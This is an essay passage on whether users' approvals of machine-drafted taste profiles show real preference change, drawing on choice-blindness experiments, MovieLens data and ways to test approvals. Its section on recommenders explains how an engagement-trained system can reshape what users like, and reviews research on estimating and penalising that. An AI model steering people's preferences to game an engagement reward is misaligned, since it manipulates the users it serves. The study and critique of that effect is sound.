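Part of the gap may come from which answers people accepted. They were most likely to correct opinions that were strong and confident, so the accepted answers included more weak opinions, which might have drifted anyway. A fairer comparison uses all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, because the tablet had chosen at random which to alter. Within minutes, these had moved 12.8 points further towards the false answer than unaltered answers had, on a 100-point scale. After a week, the difference was about 4.6 points. A second experiment with 232 people confirmed the findings.

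Half of the participants only had to acknowledge each answer, while the other half also had to explain it. Among people who accepted a false answer, the opinions of those who explained it had moved about ten points further a few minutes later than the opinions of those who only acknowledged it. Arguing for an opinion apparently helped people adopt it.

Tastes can shift in the same way. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between the same pairs of faces twice. They picked the same face again in 93 per cent of ordinary pairs, but in only 57 per cent of swapped pairs, and in 44 per cent of pairs where they had not noticed the swap.

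Other teams have found limits to these effects. Taya and colleagues also found that swaps shifted people's ratings of the faces on the same day, but the shift had disappeared when 25 of the 32 participants rated the faces again about 16 days later. In Argentina, people overlooked altered opinions about as often as in the tablet survey, but the alterations had no clear effect on how they intended to vote. After learning that their answers supposedly put them closer to the candidate they opposed, 5 per cent of the online participants with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of those with unaltered answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. None of the 56 people in a face-to-face version switched candidates, although Hall and colleagues' Swedish study had reported changes in voting intentions. A false record can apparently change a single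 opinion temporarily without changing a more important commitment.

An edit history can give the wrong date for a change in preference. Suppose the student had no particular liking for costume dramas in week 9 but approved the sentence anyway, and then began to think of herself as someone who likes them. By week 10, the profile is accurate, but the history would show the change as coming before her approval and causing it, when it came afterwards.

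Asking a user what she used to like might not show whether her preference changed. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had accepted a false record of an earlier answer later tried to recall their original answer. In 68 per cent of these cases, their memory had moved towards the false version. For unaltered answers, only 19 per cent of recollections differed from the original in any direction.

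### What people know about their own tastes

People can know a good deal about a preference even when they fail to defend it. The MovieLens members studied by Chen and colleagues predicted their own ratings of unseen films better than recommenders did. When the researchers combined every recommender's forecast with everything else the site had recorded about the member and the film, adding the member's own guess still cut the squared error by 26 per cent, so the guess contained information that the site's data did not.

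The members' advantage was largest where the site had the least data. Among the third of films with the fewest ratings, their guesses correlated at 0.65 with their later ratings, compared with 0.41 for matrix factorisation. In the genres a member had watched least, the figures were 0.74 and 0.57. New interests tend to start where there is little data, so if the student approves an entry about a kind of film she has hardly watched, her judgement is probably more reliable than the software's inference.

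But the members were judging particular films, and a summary of a member's guesses about other films could not replace her guess about the film in question. The profile sentence "Enjoys costume dramas" is also a summary, so the site might learn more by asking a member to predict her ratings of five named costume dramas than by asking her to approve the sentence.

A prediction also describes only the present, which brings in the fourth premise. A change is a difference between two times, and approving one text shows at most what the student wanted at one of them. The software wrote the previous text, about stirring stories from the past, and she never saw it. Her approval in week 9 is compatible with her having loved costume dramas since childhood. To show a change, the history would need a reliable statement of her preference from before as well as one from after.

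Even two reliable statements will differ by chance. Chen and colleagues found 1,444 cases in which a member had rated the same film twice, typically about three years apart. The two ratings were highly correlated (0.86) but identical only 49 per cent of the time. If the site treated every difference as a change of taste, it would count about half of all repeat ratings as changes. Some of these differences are surely real, but others come from mood, company or uncertainty about what four stars means. Predictions for the same five films in week 6 and week 9 would be better evidence than any single approval, as long as the site counted only shifts well beyond this ordinary variation.

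### When the recommender changed the taste

Suppose that all four premises are true. In week 6 the student did not care for costume dramas. The site then mistakenly filled her list with them, she watched three, and she came to love them. She read the new sentence carefully, and it was right. The history correctly records that her preference changed, but the site caused the change.

Some evidence suggests that recommendations have such effects. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment on MovieLens in which recommendations changed what members expected of films they had not seen, and therefore what they watched. Expecting to enjoy a film is not quite the same as having a taste for it, but the expectation can lead to the taste.

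A recommender trained to keep engagement high over a long period can do so by finding what people like or by changing what they like into something easier to supply. The second can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever raises engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll and colleagues, proposes that designers estimate such changes in preferences before releasing a recommender. Carroll and colleagues train a model on past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would respond to different recommendations, then penalise a recommender for moving preferences away from a reference point that designers consider safe.

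The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, whose preferences they could know at every moment. The table scores two recommenders against three sets of preferences, with higher scores being better.

| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had after using this recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

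The recommender without a penalty would have won if the designers had asked users at the end, even though its recommendations were worthless by the users' original preferences. A site that compared recommenders by counting approved edits could make the same mistake, since the approvals would come only from users whose tastes the recommender had already changed. The simulation can't show how strongly real recommenders change people, because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated preferences changed.

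The scores raise the question of whose approval should count. The student in week 9 has an obvious claim, because she is the one who will watch the films. We don't usually dismiss a taste just because it came from a friend, a teacher or a school project. If only her week 6 preferences counted, the site could never act on anything she had learned to like there.

However, the student's approval in week 9 is a product of the recommendations, so it can't show that they were acceptable. A site that taught its users to love whatever films were cheapest to license would also get sincere approvals. In week 6 she was free of that influence, but she had watched one costume drama in six weeks and had little basis for an opinion. Giving her earlier self a veto would protect her from the site's influence, but the decision would then rest on that limited experience.

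The question in the third row of the table, what users would have come to like without the recommender's influence, is meant to avoid both difficulties. But nobody gets random recommendations in ordinary life. If the alternative to the site were a flatmate who watches costume dramas every night, the site might have changed nothing. The designer has to choose the comparison, and the answer depends heavily on that choice.

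Her present preferences are the right guide to what the site should show her tonight, but her earlier ones have more authority over whether the site should have changed her preferences, because only her earlier self could have agreed to the change in advance. The most useful evidence would be a wish she had written before the change began. If her profile in week 5 had included "I'd like to get into historical films", the new taste would be a success by her own earlier standard. The same approval in week 9 would be a reason to investigate the site if she had instead written "I want to spend less time on long series and period films". Aspirations are therefore useful in an edit history in a way that ordinary likes and dislikes aren't, though most people will never write one.

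### Ways to test an approval

Letting users write their own edits would remove the temptation to accept a polished draft, but it would take more effort. MovieLens members ignored nearly all the prompts in Chen and colleagues' data, even though answering them required no writing. Many people would also express themselves less well, or at least think so, as the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study often did. A site could ask the student for a rough sentence and let software tidy it. In that study, drafts based on a writer's full paragraph distorted readers' impressions about half as much as drafts based on a rating alone, so this compromise would reduce the distortion but not remove it. It would not help with a taste that the recommender had created, because she would write about that just as sincerely.

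A less demanding measure is to keep the software's draft and ask the user for a reason. In the writing experiment, this cut the acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65 to 41 per cent, although Tao and colleagues found that many of the reasons were superficial. But in the tablet survey, people who explained a false answer they had accepted moved further towards it. Asking for reasons might therefore help users catch more false entries while strengthening their belief in the ones they miss.

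The site could instead ask again later. If the student approved the edit because of a momentary shift, like the one that disappeared within 16 days in Singapore, her second answer should differ from her first. Strandberg and colleagues' results suggest that a week would be too soon. The site should not show her first answer when it asks again, or she may just agree with the record again. It could have her choose between several descriptions of her taste, including the one she approved.

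It is hard to decide whether the site should use the new text before asking her again. If it does, it will recommend more costume dramas, and her second answer will partly reflect those. If it doesn't, her edit will have no effect for weeks, which would annoy anyone who had only corrected a mistake. Some people will also change their minds between the two questions, and many won't answer the second.

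Inserting false entries would test whether users pay attention. Suppose the site proposes ordinary edits along with a few that it knows to be wrong. If a user accepts every correct proposal, the share of ordinary proposals that were correct is

p = (A − f) / (1 − f)

where A is the share of ordinary proposals the user accepts and f is the share of planted ones. If she accepts 80 per cent of the ordinary proposals and 60 per cent of the planted ones, then p = (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Only half of the proposals were correct, and only five in eight of those she approved. Without the planted entries, an approval rate of 80 per cent would have looked like a sign of an accurate system.

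The estimate is reliable only if the planted entries are as plausible as the software's real mistakes, because anyone would reject an obviously absurd one. A single user can't see many of them, so the site would have to pool results from many people. The entries may also do harm, since accepting a false statement about oneself can make it partly true for a week or more. The site would have to keep the ranker from using them and tell users which entries were false soon afterwards. Users who know about the test will read later proposals more suspiciously. In Taya and colleagues' experiment, people who had noticed one swap were much more likely to notice others. This suspicion is good for the accuracy of their profiles, but it makes them a poor guide to how carefully other users read. Telling users beforehand that tests occur would be more honest, but it would also make them more suspicious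 than they would otherwise be.

None of these methods detects a sincere taste that the recommender produced. To detect one, the site needs to compare users who saw the films with users who did not. It could promote costume dramas to 1,000 randomly chosen users and not to another 1,000, then propose the same sentence to both groups. If 300 people in the first group approve it and 100 in the second, the promotion probably accounts for about 200 of the 300 approvals.

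The Argentine election study shows why the second group matters. Of the people whose answers were altered, 5 per cent changed their voting intention, but nearly as many changed in the group whose answers were not altered. Without that second group, the changes might have seemed to result from the altered answers. A third of the people with altered answers also left before the end, compared with 27 per cent of the others. If the people who leave are those who noticed something wrong, comparing only those who stay will distort the result.

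Withholding costume dramas deprives some users of films they would have enjoyed, and the comparison group can still find the films elsewhere. Some people in the first group may also have approved the edit because they discovered films they would have liked anyway had they known about them, not because the site changed their taste. Most importantly, the comparison measures the effect only on groups. It could show that the site had produced about two-thirds of the approvals, but the student could not tell whether hers was one of them.
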